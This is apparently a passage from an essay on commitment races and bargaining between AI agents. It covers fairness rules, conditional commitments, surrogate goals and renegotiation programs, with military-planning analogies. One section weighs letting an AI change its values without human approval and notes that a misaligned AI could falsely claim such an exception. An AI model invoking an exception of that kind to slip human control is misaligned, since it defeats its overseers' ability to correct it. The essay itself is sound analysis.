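Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that only foolish agents would reward somebody for committing early. Suppose he and another person can split $10 but get nothing if they disagree, and the other person insists on $6. Yudkowsky, who thinks $5 is fair, would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person would then average slightly less than $5, so he would gain nothing by demanding $6, however early he did it.

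In the illustration above, a flexible agent following the rule would accept a demand of *d* with a probability just below 50/*d*. A tough rival would then get just under 50 on average, so no developer would gain by training a tough agent.

This protection leaves an agent worse off whenever it fails to deter. Against an opponent that demands 60 regardless, about one negotiation in six would collapse, and the agent following the rule would average 33 instead of 40. An opponent might keep demanding 60 because its developer fixed the demand before hearing of the rule, because it considers 60 fair, or because it has its own rule for punishing anyone who offers less. Yudkowsky's answer works well against an opponent that makes unfair demands only when it expects to gain from them, but much less well against one with a different idea of fairness.

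### Simple rules and divided companies

AI companies, like military planners, have reasons to prefer simple plans. A developer has to convince customers, regulators and perhaps rivals that it knows what its agent will do. It can check whether an agent follows a rule like "never accept less than half" much more easily than whether it follows an instruction to "use good judgement". One of DiGiovanni's examples of an early commitment is a strong norm of impartiality in a public specification that outsiders could audit.

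A simple rule can be flexible. An agent could refer any offer outside its normal range to its owner, a rule that is easy to check and lets a person deal with unexpected cases. Anthropic left the owners out of its market, but notes that this does not reflect how it thinks companies should use agents in the real world. But a developer that wants a tough agent has a reason to avoid such referrals. They would weaken the agent's bargaining position, because an opponent who knows about them will hold out until the owner steps in.

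Divisions within a company could also make its policy hard to change. In Russia, neither faction of generals could defeat the other, so the army adopted both factions' offensives. An AI company might have one team that rewards completed deals, another that trains the model to resist manipulation, and a legal department that must approve any change. Together they could produce a set of rules that no one would have chosen as a whole, and no single group could change it. Schelling's work suggests that this rigidity would sometimes help the company. He observes that American officials can hold firm in a negotiation when everyone knows that Congress will not meet in time to change the law. The idea that AI companies work like this is a guess from the military cases, and only evidence from inside the companies could settle it.

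### Demands that depend on what the other side does

A commitment to demand 60 unless the opponent has already done so looks better than toughness or flexibility, because it gets 60 from a flexible opponent and still gets 40 from a tough one.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) warned that others would exploit such an agent. In the illustration, if two agents with this commitment both back down, they presumably split the resource evenly. But a developer that knows its rival's agent will back down can send an unconditionally tough one and get 60 instead of 50. The payoffs are then the same as in the original table, with revocable agents in place of flexible ones, so developers would still choose a tough agent one time in five and conflict would still occur 4 percent of the time.

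An agent could use a better condition, promising to cooperate if and only if its opponent has made the same promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player normally gains by cheating, this can make cooperation stable even when the game is played only once, because an agent that cheats loses the other's cooperation. Hadfield and Koh trace the idea to work by Moshe Tennenholtz on players that can read each other's programs. But the agents need a reliable way to inspect each other, which competing companies may be reluctant to provide.

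Developers could also renegotiate before their agents meet. According to *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, this can solve the problem that Fershtman and Judd found. If owners can see and revise the managers' contracts before competition starts, they can reach a range of outcomes that leave them at least as well off, up to the largest possible joint profit. This is encouraging where the alternative is a destructive conflict. In an ordinary market, though, the largest joint profit is what a cartel would earn, and it would come at customers' expense.

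### Making conflict less destructive

CLR is most hopeful about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every agent at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. The agents keep making the same demands, but conflict does less damage when those demands clash.

A surrogate goal is one way to do this. For example, a company might train its agent to mind losing a worthless trophy as much as losing a warehouse. An extortionist who would have threatened the warehouse will then prefer to threaten the trophy if destroying it costs him less. The agent gives in as often as before, but when it refuses and he carries out his threat, the company loses only a trophy.

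DiGiovanni and colleagues describe another method, the renegotiation program, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Each agent has a default policy and a rule for proposing an improvement on the outcome the defaults would produce. If both agents propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. In CLR's example, two agents are negotiating over which values to give a successor. One demands an 80 percent share and the other 50 percent, and their default policies would end with one of them setting off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, both still try to seize control, but neither uses the device.

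That is still a fight, but the agents haven't had to agree on a fair division. This is a great advantage for agents trained by different companies, because they may never agree on one. They do have to settle on the same improvement, which can be difficult when there are several.

Making conflict less damaging can also encourage higher demands. Suppose both developers in the illustration know that renegotiation will give each of them 20 after a clash instead of nothing. The formula for *k* at 20 applies again, so each chooses tough one time in three instead of one in five. Clashes rise from 4 to about 11 percent, and each developer's average falls from 48 to about 47. If renegotiation gave them 40 after a clash, as much as giving in, a tough agent would never do worse than a flexible one. Both developers might then choose tough and average only 40. Adding renegotiation is therefore safe when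 agents' demands are already fixed, but it may not be when developers choose those demands knowing about it.

CLR recognizes this problem and compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects agents to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so does not encourage the other side to demand more. One possible test is whether an agent would make the same demands if its opponent refused to take part. A stricter test is whether it would make them if it had never expected the opponent to take part, but this would be hard to apply to a company that had known about renegotiation throughout training.

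### How a ban on changing values could backfire

CLR thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without prompting, but worries that a developer could rule them out by accident. Its main example is a company that strictly prohibits its AI from changing its values without human approval. The company reasonably wants to stop the system from drifting away from the values it was trained to have, but adopting a surrogate goal is also a change of values. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt one, even to limit the damage.

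This resembles Moltke's decision to cancel the eastern deployment plan, which also removed an option that seemed unlikely to matter, long before anyone needed it. CLR suggests adding an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human, and thinks the added risk would be minimal. A cautious developer may disagree, because the AI itself would have to judge whether humans were out of reach and whether the new goal qualified. An AI with bad values would have an incentive to claim the exception when it did not apply.

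Some researchers argue that surrogate goals work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal will suffer if an opponent attacks that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If the demands are set first, whoever sets them doesn't yet have that reason. A developer might therefore have to act early to keep surrogate goals available, but acting early is also what makes commitment races dangerous. CLR adds that training models to avoid closing off options could make them delay useful commitments for too long.

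### Replacing the model

An AI company can replace its agents much more often than a country could replace its general staff. Anthropic ran its market in December 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, and by the following April was calling it the company's "then-frontier model". A bad bargaining policy might therefore last only a few months. Frequent replacement doesn't affect a ten-minute negotiation, but it makes toughness less useful in a long dispute, because an opponent who expects a more reasonable model can wait for it.

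But armies also revised their plans often, sometimes without changing the main idea. In Germany, Moltke altered much of Schlieffen's plan but still meant to attack France first. The main idea did change in France in 1911 and in Russia by 1912, when opponents of defence prevailed within the army.

New versions of a model could likewise keep an old bargaining policy if the developer reuses the same training data, rewards and practice opponents. The developer would have to notice that the policy was a problem and then deliberately change one of these. Revising a plan can even make it more rigid, as it did in 1913 when Moltke dropped the eastern deployment. A company could make the same mistake by removing rarely used responses from its next model to make it cheaper or easier to test.
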